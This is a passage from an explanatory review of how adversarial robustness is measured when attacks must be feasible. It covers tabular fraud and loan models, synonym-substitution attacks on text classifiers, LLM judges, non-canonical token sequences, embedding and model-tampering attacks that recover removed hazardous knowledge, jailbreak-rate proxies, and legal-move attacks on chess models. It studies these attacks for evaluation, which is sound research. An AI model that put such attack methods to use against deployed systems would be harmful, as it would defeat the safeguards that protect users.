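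This affects how to interpret the benchmark's model rankings. Zeng and colleagues compared the neural network with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and with an ensemble that averages the predictions of these two models and a logistic regression. They used Square Attack, which needs no gradients. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranked first under A with 0.109 and XGBoost last with 0.037. Under B, XGBoost ranked first with 0.548 and the neural network last with 0.432. On the loans, XGBoost ranked first under A and the ensemble ranked first under B.

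These reversals come from comparing only A with B, so they don't show how the models would rank under a constrained attack. For the neural network, B's scores are within 0.003 of the clean scores on all three datasets with rules, so the comparison is nearly the same as comparing models under unconstrained attack with models under no attack.

A separate comparison of defences includes C2 scores for the neural network and the ensemble, but not XGBoost. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network scored 0.412 and the ensemble 0.030, although the ensemble was ahead under B. It is unclear how the ensemble was attacked, because CAPGD can't compute gradients through XGBoost and the benchmark lists Square Attack only for A and B.

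The choice of attack can affect scores as much as the protocol does. On CCFD, XGBoost scored 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, both of which work without gradients. HopSkipJump searches for the nearest input that the model misclassifies and may have made larger changes, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

### TabularBench's results

*TabularBench* gives stronger evidence about rankings because it includes a constrained attack on every model. The table shows its results for five neural networks with ordinary training. The figures again cover only the critical class, so "before" is the model's recall on that class.

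| Model | Phishing: before | Unconstrained | Constrained | Loans: before | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| VIME | 92.5% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.4% |
| TabNet | 93.4% | 29.9% | 11.0% | 67.4% | 67.4% | 0.4% |

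A company that used the unconstrained column to choose a phishing detector would pick RLN, which catches only 10.8% of phishing addresses under constrained attack. On the loan data, STG is last in the same column, yet it is the only one of the five models that withstands more than half of feasible attacks.

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that ignoring the rules overstates robustness. This seems to contradict the set-inclusion argument, according to which infeasible inputs can only make the true worst case look worse. The apparent contradiction arises because the benchmark restores the original record whenever an attack breaks a rule, which makes its "unconstrained" column closer to post-hoc filtering. On the loans, the unconstrained attack evidently broke a rule almost every time, so the column repeats the clean results. Consistent with this, across the loan models with ordinary training,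 the constrained score correlates equally (0.15) with the clean and unconstrained scores.

The full benchmark covers more than 200 models. Adversarial training often helped. It raised TabTransformer's constrained score on the loan data from 7.9% to 70.3%, but on the same data it cut STG's recall before any attack from 66.4% to 15.6%. Adding synthetic records to the training data had mixed effects, and no method was consistently the best. The simplest method, Cutmix, which mixes the fields of two real records from the same class, gave the best result in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and model. All five models stayed above 90% on the malware data, but the attack may have missed errors because those records have 24,222 columns, which makes them hard to search.

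Scoring only the critical class also distorts the leaderboard. Among the STG models for botnet traffic, the one with the highest constrained score catches 98.3% of botnet records under attack. But only 1.3% of the records it flags are botnet traffic, which implies about 31,000 false alarms in a test set of 55,000. An STG model with ordinary training catches 95.3% under attack with about 7 false alarms. The leaderboard also lists precision, but sorting by the robust score puts the worse detector first.

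### Discounting unrealistic records

Instead of removing infeasible records, AURORA, the evaluation tool by Silva and colleagues, gives them less weight. It sets a distance threshold T for each dataset, equal to 2 for every categorical field plus the absolute medians of the numeric fields. If an altered record's distance from the original exceeds T by x, the results get the weight

- 1, if x = 0,
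- 1 − 0.9x/T, if x is between 0 and T,
- T / (20(x − T/2)), if x is greater than T.

The weight gets very small but never reaches zero. In a test of the tool on a network intrusion detector with 1,000 records, an unconstrained HopSkipJump attack changed 81.8% of predictions. Its distance was 147.22, well above the threshold of 4.03, so its weight was about 0.0014 and its adjusted rate was 0.12%. A version of the attack that corrected the categories changed 42.9% of predictions and kept its full weight.

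AURORA's discount depends more on a record's distance from the original than on whether the record is valid. An invalid category adds a penalty only if the record is already beyond the distance threshold. By the published definitions, a connection that is half TCP and half UDP differs from the original in two columns, so its distance is 2 and it counts in full. AURORA also doesn't check relations between fields, so it would accept the 10,000 loan with an instalment of 300.

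The tool combines three percentages into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 − (adjusted targeted success + adjusted misclassification + relative loss of accuracy) / 3.

In the worst-case version, which uses the most effective attack for each goal, the detector scored 73 under unconstrained attacks and 13 under constrained ones. Without the discount, the unconstrained score would have been 12. The discount made a vulnerable model look robust because the tool counted unrealistic attacks as failed. Silva and colleagues warn that users could misjudge a model in this way.

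Even the score of 73 counts invalid records, because the loss of accuracy isn't discounted and accounts for nearly all of the 27 lost points. The score of 13 comes entirely from A2PM, an attack for tabular data that the unconstrained set didn't include. With only the constrained version of HopSkipJump, the score would have been about 56, so the gap between 73 and 13 reflects a better attack as well as the feasibility rules.

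AURORA's standard score averages over all attacks instead of taking the strongest. One attack, Zeroth Order Optimization, never changed a prediction, so including it made the model look more robust.

### Leaving records out of the denominator

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested models that classify an input by its similarity to training examples. For tabular data, they used CaFA, the attack that mines its own rules, and computed accuracy only on the altered records that satisfied those rules.

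On the bank marketing data, some models were more accurate under attack than before it once the records that broke the rules were dropped. The neural network went from 87.8% to 90.3% after the first stage of the attack at the smallest budget, and one of the kernel models went from 89.7% to 91.9% at the largest. The dropped records probably included a disproportionate share of the models' errors.

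Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust than the neural network on the bank and phishing data. After CaFA's correction stage at the largest budget, the kernel model classified 85.9% of bank records correctly and the neural network 64.6%. That gap may be real, but the attack runs separately against each model and can leave a different set of feasible records for each. The two percentages can't be compared without knowing how many records each is based on.

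An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two models, R and S, each classify 900 of 1,000 test records correctly, and a tester attacks those 900:

| Result of the attack | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible, model wrong | 240 | 400 |
| Feasible, model still right | 60 | 400 |
| Infeasible, model wrong | 540 | 80 |
| Infeasible, model still right | 60 | 20 |

The same counts give very different scores:

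| Scoring rule | Calculation for R | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, counting every altered record | 120 / 1,000 | 12.0% | 42.0% |
| Robust accuracy, restoring the original if infeasible | 660 / 1,000 | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Robust accuracy, dropping infeasible records | 60 / 300 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Feasible attack success rate | 240 / 900 | 26.7% | 44.4% |
| Filtered success rate | 240 / 780 | 30.8% | 83.3% |

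R looks more robust than S if the tester replaces infeasible inputs with the original records, but less robust if the tester drops the infeasible inputs. Neither result settles which model is safer, because for 600 of R's records the attack produced only an infeasible input, and nobody has checked whether a feasible one would also work. R's accuracy under the best feasible attack is at most 66% and could be far lower. To find out, the tester would have to run a constrained attack on those 600 records.

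### What a report must state

A reader could calculate every score in that table from six counts: the number of test records, how many the model classified correctly before the attack, how many the tester attacked, how many altered records were feasible, how many fooled the model, and how many were feasible and also fooled the model. The tester also has to report how they handled the infeasible records, since that choice alone moved R from 20% to 66%.

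Zeng and colleagues recommend publishing the clean and robust PR-AUC together with the share of feasible records, the number of feasible flips and the filtered success rate. This is better than a single score, but a number of flips is hard to interpret without a total. If they attacked the whole Sparkov test set, 13 flips would be 0.05% of about 25,900 payments. If all 13 were frauds that went undetected, they would be about 8% of the frauds. The filtered success rate doesn't solve this problem, because it is 100% under C2 on all three datasets with rules, whether the attack flipped 4 predictions or 2,832.

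Success rates for attacks that transfer from a substitute model also depend on which records are counted. Dyrmishi and colleagues define the transfer rate as the share of altered records that fool the target, out of those that fooled the substitute. If 100 of 1,000 records fool the substitute and 50 of those also fool the target, the transfer rate is 50%, but the attacker has succeeded on only 5% of all records.

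A random-noise baseline helps show how much of the damage comes from the attacker's search. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies models that classify new rows using labelled example rows. It subtracts the error rate under random noise from the error rate under an attack of the same size. If an attack changes 30% of predictions and noise changes 25%, the search adds 5 percentage points. In a constrained test, the random changes would have to be feasible too.

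Some benchmarks also measure how noticeable an attack is. *TabAttackBench* (2025) reports proximity, sparsity, deviation and sensitivity alongside the success rate. These metrics cover things such as how far a record moved and how many fields changed, so they help to judge plausibility but don't replace a feasibility check.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes a related point about tests that try to get chatbots to break their rules. Success rates are comparable only if they measure the same quantity and the test cases represent the behaviour in question. In one of its examples, a high success rate came from supposedly harmful prompts that were not harmful.

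Two robustness scores for tabular models are comparable only if the testers used the same feasibility rules and tolerance, let the attacker change the same fields, and attacked the same class of records. Testers should also give the attack budget in the original units, because a reader can judge whether a borrower could plausibly change a loan by $900 but can't judge that from "ε = 0.1".

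## What counts as a feasible change to a text?

Apart from length limits and banned characters, almost any string is a feasible text input, because a person could write it and it would reach the model. Loan records are more constrained, since a lender's software will not produce a loan whose instalment contradicts its own terms. Researchers who call an attack on text unrealistic usually mean that the altered text has a new meaning, contains strange grammar or would make a reader suspicious, rather than that it could not occur. Language models do have infeasible inputs in this strict sense, but they arise later, when software converts the text into numbers.

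### Four constraints

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the limits on attacks into four kinds and illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Requirement | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "summer's day" becomes "winter's day" |
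| Grammaticality | The change introduces no grammatical errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | Most characters stay the same | "summer's" becomes "5umm3r's", with similar damage to other words |
| Non-suspicion | The text does not look altered | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

Overlap limits the size of the perturbation, counted in characters, and non-suspicion requires the text to seem plausible to a human reader. The semantics constraint is meant to keep the correct label unchanged, and it usually does. It fails for a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, because replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

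An attacker can often ignore some of these limits. Someone who uploads a pirated PDF doesn't have to hide the alterations, because the readers know the file is illegal and only want the content. The author of an abusive comment may not need correct grammar, though a plagiarist does. Overlap matters little to someone who can rephrase a whole message. Misspellings are also common in practice. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) collected more than 600,000 character-level changes from human-written text.

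Preserving meaning is the hardest constraint to give up. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) point out in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* that getting hate speech past a filter is a failure if nobody perceives it as hateful.

### How people judged two synonym attacks

Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two leading attacks on text classifiers at the time. Both replace words with supposed synonyms and had high reported success rates. The researchers ran them on film and business reviews, which a classifier had to label positive or negative. They then took 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset, and paid ten people to rate each one.

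The raters scored from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. Morris and colleagues required an average of at least 4, which corresponds to "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. Earlier studies often asked how "similar" two texts were. That question favours synonym attacks, because people tend to call texts similar if they share most of their words.

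The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's changes and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural noun, which rose from 20 cases to 294 across 3,115 examples.

Raters also guessed which short film reviews a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They caught 57% of the altered reviews and wrongly flagged 19% of the genuine ones.

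A change of meaning can distort a robustness score. For example, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's answer changed from positive to negative. The test counted this as an error, but a human reader might well agree with the new answer.

### What happened under stricter limits

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search method but set stricter limits on the changes it could make. TextFooler represents words as vectors and measures their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way. It originally accepted any replacement with a similarity of at least 0.5. Morris and colleagues used further human ratings to raise this minimum to 0.9 and to require a similarity of at least 0.98 between the whole original and changed passages. They also rejected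 changes that introduced an error detected by LanguageTool.

The table shows the results against BERT, a language model trained further for each task. The task in the last two datasets is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and nobody rated the altered texts for these two.

| Dataset | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
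| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the fall came from the limit on word similarity. Without it, success rose again to between 53% and 87%. Removing only the grammar check raised success by less than 2 percentage points on every dataset.

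These results show that most of the original successes depended on loose limits, but they don't show that BERT withstands 85% or more of meaning-preserving changes. A similarity threshold can reject a good replacement, just as a false rule can reject a genuine loan. The raters who helped set the word threshold saw word pairs outside any sentence, although many words are interchangeable only in some contexts. The attack also tried only word swaps, so the test left out most ways of rephrasing a sentence.

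The stricter limits also helped to show which attack had the better search method. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's, but GeneticAttack had required a word similarity of 0.75, while TextFooler had required only 0.5. Morris and colleagues ran both searches on 1,000 short film reviews under the same limits. With TextFooler's loose limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 95.0% of reviews and TextFooler's on 91.1%. With the strict limits, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%, a gap that could be due to chance. TextFooler's apparent lead had therefore come from accepting worse replacements. Its search needed far fewer queries, though, averaging 27 per review under the strict limits, compared with 4,432 for GeneticAttack.

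### Why automatic checks miss bad substitutions

Dictionaries list synonyms for every sense of a word, so an attack can easily pick a synonym for the wrong sense. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a film review containing "I highly recommend it". "Commend" fits, but "urge" is a synonym only for another sense of "recommend". They examined 26,600 replacements by an attack that takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. Only about 20% matched the sense of the original word, while 75% matched a different sense.

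The share of acceptable replacements may be higher than 20%, because software chose the sense of each word and WordNet doesn't list every word that would fit. But Chiang and Lee also found that similarity scores let through many replacements that change the meaning, and that LanguageTool misses most wrongly inflected verbs. The finding about LanguageTool weakens Morris and colleagues' result that their stricter attack introduced no grammatical errors. They checked for errors with LanguageTool, which the attack had already used to reject candidates.

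The alternative is to have people check every altered text. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark for language models, did this for a range of attacks. For most attacks, human checks removed more than 85% of the successful examples, and no attack then had a success rate above 11%. The texts were filtered only after the attacks had run, so, as in the tabular tests, the success rates may be low partly because the attacks never searched for acceptable texts.

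### Do readers notice?

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a much larger survey, with 378 participants and more than 3,000 texts. They used nine attacks that replace words in film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time in random order.

| Measure | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants gave the expected label | 88.8% | 71.9% |
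| Participants suspected a computer had altered the text | 21.4% | 60.3% |
| Average clarity of meaning (1 to 4) | 3.44 | 2.60 |

For two of the attacks, participants gave the expected label only 55.4% of the time, barely better than guessing between positive and negative. For TextFooler they did so 85.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from their rate on the original texts. Morris and colleagues' raters doubted that TextFooler preserved meaning, but both findings can hold because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly positive. Whether TextFooler's changes are acceptable therefore depends on whether the attacker needs to convey a whole message or only a sentiment.

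Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated as not clear, but only 25.5% of those they rated as very clear. They said that 40.6% of the altered texts contained new errors, while the grammar checker LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that wherever people read the text, such attacks would be less effective than tests on models alone suggest. But their participants knew that a computer had altered some of the texts, and half of the texts in the first part of the survey were altered. A moderator who isn't expecting alterations would probably notice fewer. The moderator would also face many more false alarms. If 1 in 100 texts were altered and people suspected texts at the same rates as in the survey, they would suspect about 22 of every 100, and fewer than 3% of those would be altered.

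### Attacks written by language models

Language models can rewrite whole passages fluently, so attackers are now less hindered by the clumsy wording that made many word swaps noticeable. *Q-FAKER* (2025) asked four people to rate attack texts written with a language model. On one dataset, they gave the correct label to 84% of the originals and 82% of the altered texts, and rated the altered texts slightly more natural (4.11 compared with 3.93).

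Fluent text can still have the wrong meaning, so a limit on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, can't replace a check on meaning. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026), three PhD students rated rewritten abstracts of research papers from 0 to 2. Abstracts from an attack with no requirement to preserve meaning scored 1.4 to 1.6 for naturalness, but only 0.5 to 0.7 for meaning. Abstracts from an attack with this requirement scored 1.7 to 1.8 for meaning, about the same as ordinary paraphrases. But an average of 1.7 means that the rater saw some change of meaning in 15% to 30% of the abstracts, which could include changes to a paper's claims.

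### Language models as judges of meaning

Checking thousands of altered texts by hand is expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models for this as well. On ordinary edits, the best of these judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a model's judgements of whether two texts mean the same thing with those of two people on 150 examples. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.68 between the model and one person, 0.64 between the model and the other, and 0.63 between the two people.

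Whether a change counts as feasible also depends on how the texts are compared. *D-Judge* (2026) evaluated an entailment check, which tests whether each of two texts follows from the other. Such a check can distinguish "a summer's day" from "a winter's day" even if their vectors are similar. In a sample of 100 rewritten chatbot answers, people agreed with the check on 90% of the rewrites it accepted, and the check did better than a comparison of vectors.

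A figure like 90% depends on how many of the texts were valid to begin with. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) compared two language models' judgments of 529 edited reviews with human labels. The models' acceptance rule rejected 84% of the failed edits, and 94% of the edits it accepted were correct. But it also rejected half of the correct edits, partly for fluency faults that the human labels didn't cover.

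The 94% was high because 83% of the edits were correct before any check. Attacks may produce a far smaller share of correct edits. Suppose an attack changes a classifier's answer on all of 1,000 texts but preserves the meaning of only 300. The same rule would accept 150 of the 300 valid edits and 112 of the 700 invalid ones. The tester would report a success rate of 26%, close to the true 30%, although 43% of the counted edits would be invalid.

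Judges may also do worse on attacks than on ordinary text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to audit language models that judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Their accuracy often fell to near chance on answers produced under attack, and many attacks' reported success was inflated by harmless answers that the judges had marked as harmful. These judges rated a model's answers rather than changes to its input, but a judge that decides whether an edit preserves meaning could have the same problem. An attack that tries many edits and keeps those the judge accepts will also keep the ones it accepts by mistake.

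### Token sequences that no text produces

Before a language model receives a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the word "cat" with a space before it. The list may allow this string to be split into one token, two (the space and "cat") or three (the space, "c" and "at"). A standard tokenizer always produces the same split, called the canonical one, and a user who types the word can't change it.

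An attack that edits tokens directly can therefore produce a sequence that no typed text would. A tester can detect this by converting the tokens to text and tokenizing that text again. If D is the first step and T the second, a sequence t is reachable only if

T(D(t)) = t.

*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) traces the term "unreachable tokens" to Land and Bartolo (2024), who applied this test to single tokens.

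The test has to cover the whole conversation. Suppose a message ends in "sun" and the attack adds "flower". Each part may pass on its own, but the tokenizer may turn the combined text into a single token for "sunflower", which makes the sequence of two separate tokens unreachable. According to *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, earlier tools checked only the added part. Checking the whole conversation caught 2% more unreachable sequences among 750,000 candidates, and the problem affected 94% of the test runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that passed the older checks were unreachable.

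Fixing this and other tokenization faults raised attack success by up to 28% on some models. The faulty tools had made those models look more robust than they were.

Unlike the half-Visa card, unreachable sequences have a correct answer, because they still spell out an ordinary text. When Zheng and colleagues gave three models randomly chosen non-canonical splits in 20 benchmarks, the models kept 93.4%, 87.7% and 73.1% of their usual performance. One model's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the researchers grouped the digits from the right. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found large differences in robustness between languages, models and tasks.

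A token sequence that no text produces is a threat only if the attacker can pass tokens directly to the model. Companies that host models usually accept only text, so their customers can't submit such a sequence, but someone who runs a downloaded model can give it any tokens they like.

### Perturbed embeddings

The model next replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. A tester can use gradients to change these numbers slightly, much as PGD does with pixels. But the tokenizer has a limited number of tokens, so nearly all points in the embedding space match none of them. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) trained classifiers on such points to improve their accuracy on ordinary text. It states that the method is not meant as a defence against an attacker, because the altered embeddings match no word and an attacker presumably can't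 access that part of the model.

A certificate over embeddings may cover only the original text, just as the earlier certificate for payments didn't cover any change of card network. It also doesn't cover added words, because they lengthen the sequence. An embedding attack that finds an error shows only that the model fails at that point in embedding space.

These tests may still help predict how a model will respond to text. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied 65 versions of a small Llama model from which developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. Embedding attacks tended to recover more of this knowledge from versions that were more vulnerable to text attacks.

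The cautious estimates came from a different method, briefly retraining the model. The better of two retraining attacks recovered at least as much as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 versions. It did at least as well as a separate text attack by the UK AI Security Institute on 60 versions, and the correlations between attacks were weaker. Che and colleagues tested nine chat models and found no clear correlation between tampering and text attacks. Retraining also produces a different model, so its results are an observed pattern, not a mathematical bound on what a user could achieve by typing.

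In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) measured how often 33 small open models complied with 300 harmful requests under six text attacks. The text attacks took about 29 minutes of computing per request, compared with 5 seconds for an embedding attack and 1 second for typing the request unchanged. Embedding attacks predicted the models' order of robustness well, but unchanged requests predicted it better when there were 50 or more of them. Across model families, the rank correlation between results from the unchanged requests and the text attacks was 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order.

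The unchanged requests gave a good ranking but a poor estimate of risk. They generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the text attacks could almost always defeat. To estimate how often a determined user could succeed by typing, a tester still has to run attacks that produce text.

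## What counts as a feasible history for a sequence model?

A chess game, car journey, patient record or business-process event log is feasible only if it is reachable, meaning that each step is possible given the steps before it. Changing one step can therefore make everything after it impossible. In ordinary text, by contrast, an attacker can change almost any word and still have something a person could have typed.

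### Allowed continuations

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, write W(s) for the set of steps that the rules allow after a history s. A sequence a₁ … aₖ is valid if

aᵢ ∈ W(a₁ … aᵢ₋₁) for every i from 1 to k.

In chess, W(s) is the set of legal moves, which depends on the whole history as well as on where the pieces stand. For example, a king that has moved and returned to its original square may no longer castle.

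The following short game lists each move as its starting square and destination: e2e4, e7e5, f1c4, b8c6, d1h5, g8f6, h5f7. The last move is checkmate, which leaves W empty. Suppose an attacker edits the first move of this finished record. If the pawn goes to e3 instead of e4, all the later moves are still legal and the game ends in checkmate. If White plays a2a3 instead, the pawn on e2 blocks both the bishop and the queen, and White's other three moves become illegal. Both edits change one move, so a budget that counts changed moves treats them as equal.

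An attacker who edits finished records has to filter out infeasible results afterward. An attacker can instead build the history one step at a time, choosing each step from W(s), so that it is valid at every point. This also suits cases where the attacker controls only some of the steps. In chess, for example, the opponent may answer a new move differently, so the attacker can't assume that the rest of the old game would still have happened.

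### An attacker who plays only legal moves

Balogh and Jelasity used step-by-step construction to test whether models trained on game records had learned the rules of chess. Such a model M assigns a probability M(a | s) to each possible next move a. Let m(s) be the move it then plays. In the main tests, the model always took the most probable option. The model is sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every valid s at which W(s) is not empty.

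A single legal history after which the model makes an illegal move is enough to disprove soundness, but failing to find one doesn't prove the model is sound. A model that makes only one of the legal moves after each history is still sound.

The attacker plays White and the model plays Black. Each game starts from one of 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the model's training data, and the attack succeeds as soon as the model's reply breaks the rules. Balogh and Jelasity compared five ways of choosing White's move, two of which are baselines (random moves and the model's own moves):

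| Attacker | Which legal move White plays |
|---|---|
| Illegal-move oracle | The one after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply |
| Board-state oracle | The one that causes the largest error in a probe, a small classifier that reads the position from the model's internal activations |
| Adversarial detours | The one the model considers least probable |
| Random moves | Any, chosen at random |
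| Model's own moves | The one the model considers most probable |

In symbols, the illegal-move oracle chooses the a in W(s) that maximises

max M(b | s a), taken over all b not in W(s a).

It looks one reply ahead and needs the model's probabilities, but not its gradients.

The researchers trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games between the chess engine Stockfish and other engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. No game was longer than 150 moves, counting both sides.

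The standard objective was to predict the next token, usually a square. A second objective trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal options. The other two were these same objectives with the added task of predicting what stands on every square of the board.

### How often the model broke the rules

The next-token model trained on 10 million random games looked reliable in an ordinary test. On 10,000 unseen games, 99.86% of its moves were legal. The attacks gave a very different picture:

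| Attacker | Attack success rate | Illegal move | Wrongly predicted end of game | Average moves after the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move oracle | 97.2% | 44.5% | 50.2% | 51.5 |
| Random moves | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 106.5 |
| Board-state oracle | 54.1% | 13.4% | 38.2% | 43.9 |
| Adversarial detours | 51.6% | 25.6% | 3.7% | 96.7 |
| Model's own moves | 17.2% | 6.0% | 9.2% | 46.7 |

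The contrast with 99.86% arises partly because that figure is a share of moves, while the attack success rate is a share of games, and a single illegal move makes the whole game count as a failure. An average random game has about 97 moves. With an independent 0.14% chance of error at each move, about one game in eight would contain an illegal move even without an attacker.

Game length also affects the comparison between attackers. Games with random White moves lasted more than twice as long as games with the model's own moves, which gave the model more chances to fail. Games with the illegal-move oracle were about as short as those with the model's own moves, yet the oracle succeeded more than five times as often.

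More than half of the oracle's successes came from the model predicting that the game was over when it wasn't. This is an error for a model trained on random games, because none of those games ended in resignation or an agreed draw. But the 97.2% therefore isn't a rate of illegal moves alone. The published breakdown is also incomplete. For random moves, the two kinds of failure add up to 25.7%, far below the 67.3% total. Balogh and Jelasity separately list malformed moves, such as one with no starting square, and these may account for some of the difference.

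Errors are harder to define for the Lichess models. About 70% of the games in that dataset end early, mostly because a player resigns or both players agree to a draw. When the next-token model faced its own preferred moves, the attack succeeded in 28.7% of games. Wrong endings accounted for 21.2 percentage points and illegal moves for only 3.0. Resigning is legal in chess, so the model may sometimes have been imitating a human who resigns. The test counts this as a failure because its W does not include resignation.

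Another problem with a single success rate is that it can depend on how long games are allowed to run. Trained on the 10 million random games with the objective that covers all legal moves, the model lasted an average of 81 moves against the illegal-move oracle, compared with 51.5 for the next-token model, but it eventually failed in 99.2% of games. Many of the models, especially those trained with this objective on large datasets, suddenly became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the limit in the training data, although longer games are legal. A tester who stopped every game at move 150 would probably have reported much lower success rates. The permitted length of a history therefore works like a perturbation budget and belongs in the threat model.

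The attack on the board probe was weak, although it caused large errors in the probe's reading of the position. Of the illegal moves it provoked from the next-token model in the table, only 14.4% would have been legal on the board that the probe reported. Training a model to report the board made little difference to its soundness. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probe's board has little causal influence on the model's choice of move.

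A repeat of the main test with a different architecture, LLaMA, gave similar results on the 10 million random games: 97.9% for the illegal-move oracle, 70.3% for random moves and 28.5% for the model's own moves.

### Legal games that no sensible player would produce

Every history in these tests is feasible, since White could play those moves against a real opponent. The histories can still be implausible as human games, because White does not have to play well. A sensible player would not give away a queen just because a model has rarely seen the resulting position. Plausibility also depends on the population the tester has in mind, so a random White move that would be very strange for a model trained on Lichess games is ordinary for one trained on random games.

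The Lichess models show how much this matters. From openings in its training data, the next-token model lost to the illegal-move oracle in nearly 40% of games, far fewer than the model trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity then started from random legal openings:

| Start of the game | Illegal-move oracle | Random moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | Nearly 40% | 10.7% |
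| 20 random moves | 66.7% | 24.4% |
| 40 random moves | 78.5% | 36.0% |
| 60 random moves | 86.4% | 49.5% |

The proposed explanation is that a model trained on human games concentrates on the few moves that are both legal and good, which keeps the game in positions similar to those in its training data. The random openings were also longer than the original ones, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of strangeness from the effect of length.

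Whether the strange games should count depends on the purpose of the test. They are fair evidence about whether the model has learned the rules, because the rules apply in every legal position. They are much weaker evidence about how often someone playing a normal game would see an illegal reply. To estimate that, the tester needs to measure the failure rate in games between the model and typical opponents.

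### When nobody can list the allowed steps

Unlike legal chess moves, which a short program can generate, the images that might come next from a car's camera can't all be listed by a program. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates two conditions for such an image. It is valid if the environment could produce it under some course of action, and history-aligned if it could also follow the images the agent has already received. A picture of an empty pedestrian crossing is valid, but it isn't history-aligned if a picture from a split second earlier shows someone standing in the middle.

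Sun and colleagues could not compute either set exactly. They used a generative model trained on normal runs to produce likely next images and an anomaly detector to steer the model away from odd ones. In one example, the attack removes pedestrians from a car's view so that the car fails to brake. Across several simulated environments, the attack cut the agents' total reward by more than 50%. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) showed that software could detect earlier attacks because they often neglected the history.

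### Trajectories that a car could drive

Self-driving cars use the recent positions of nearby vehicles to predict where those vehicles will go. An attacker driving one of those vehicles can try to distort the prediction, but only with movements the vehicle can make. Many tests have instead changed the recorded positions directly.

Small changes of position can require impossible forces. Suppose software records the position of a car travelling at constant speed every 0.1 seconds. If an attack moves one recorded point forward by 0.1 metres, the car must speed up by 1 m/s to reach it, then slow to 1 m/s below its original speed to rejoin its old path. This requires accelerations of 10, −20 and 10 m/s², the second of which is about twice the acceleration of gravity.

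Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, changed the car's controls instead. For acceleration a, path curvature κ, speed v, heading θ and time step Δt, their vehicle model includes

v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t)Δt,

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t)κ(t)Δt.

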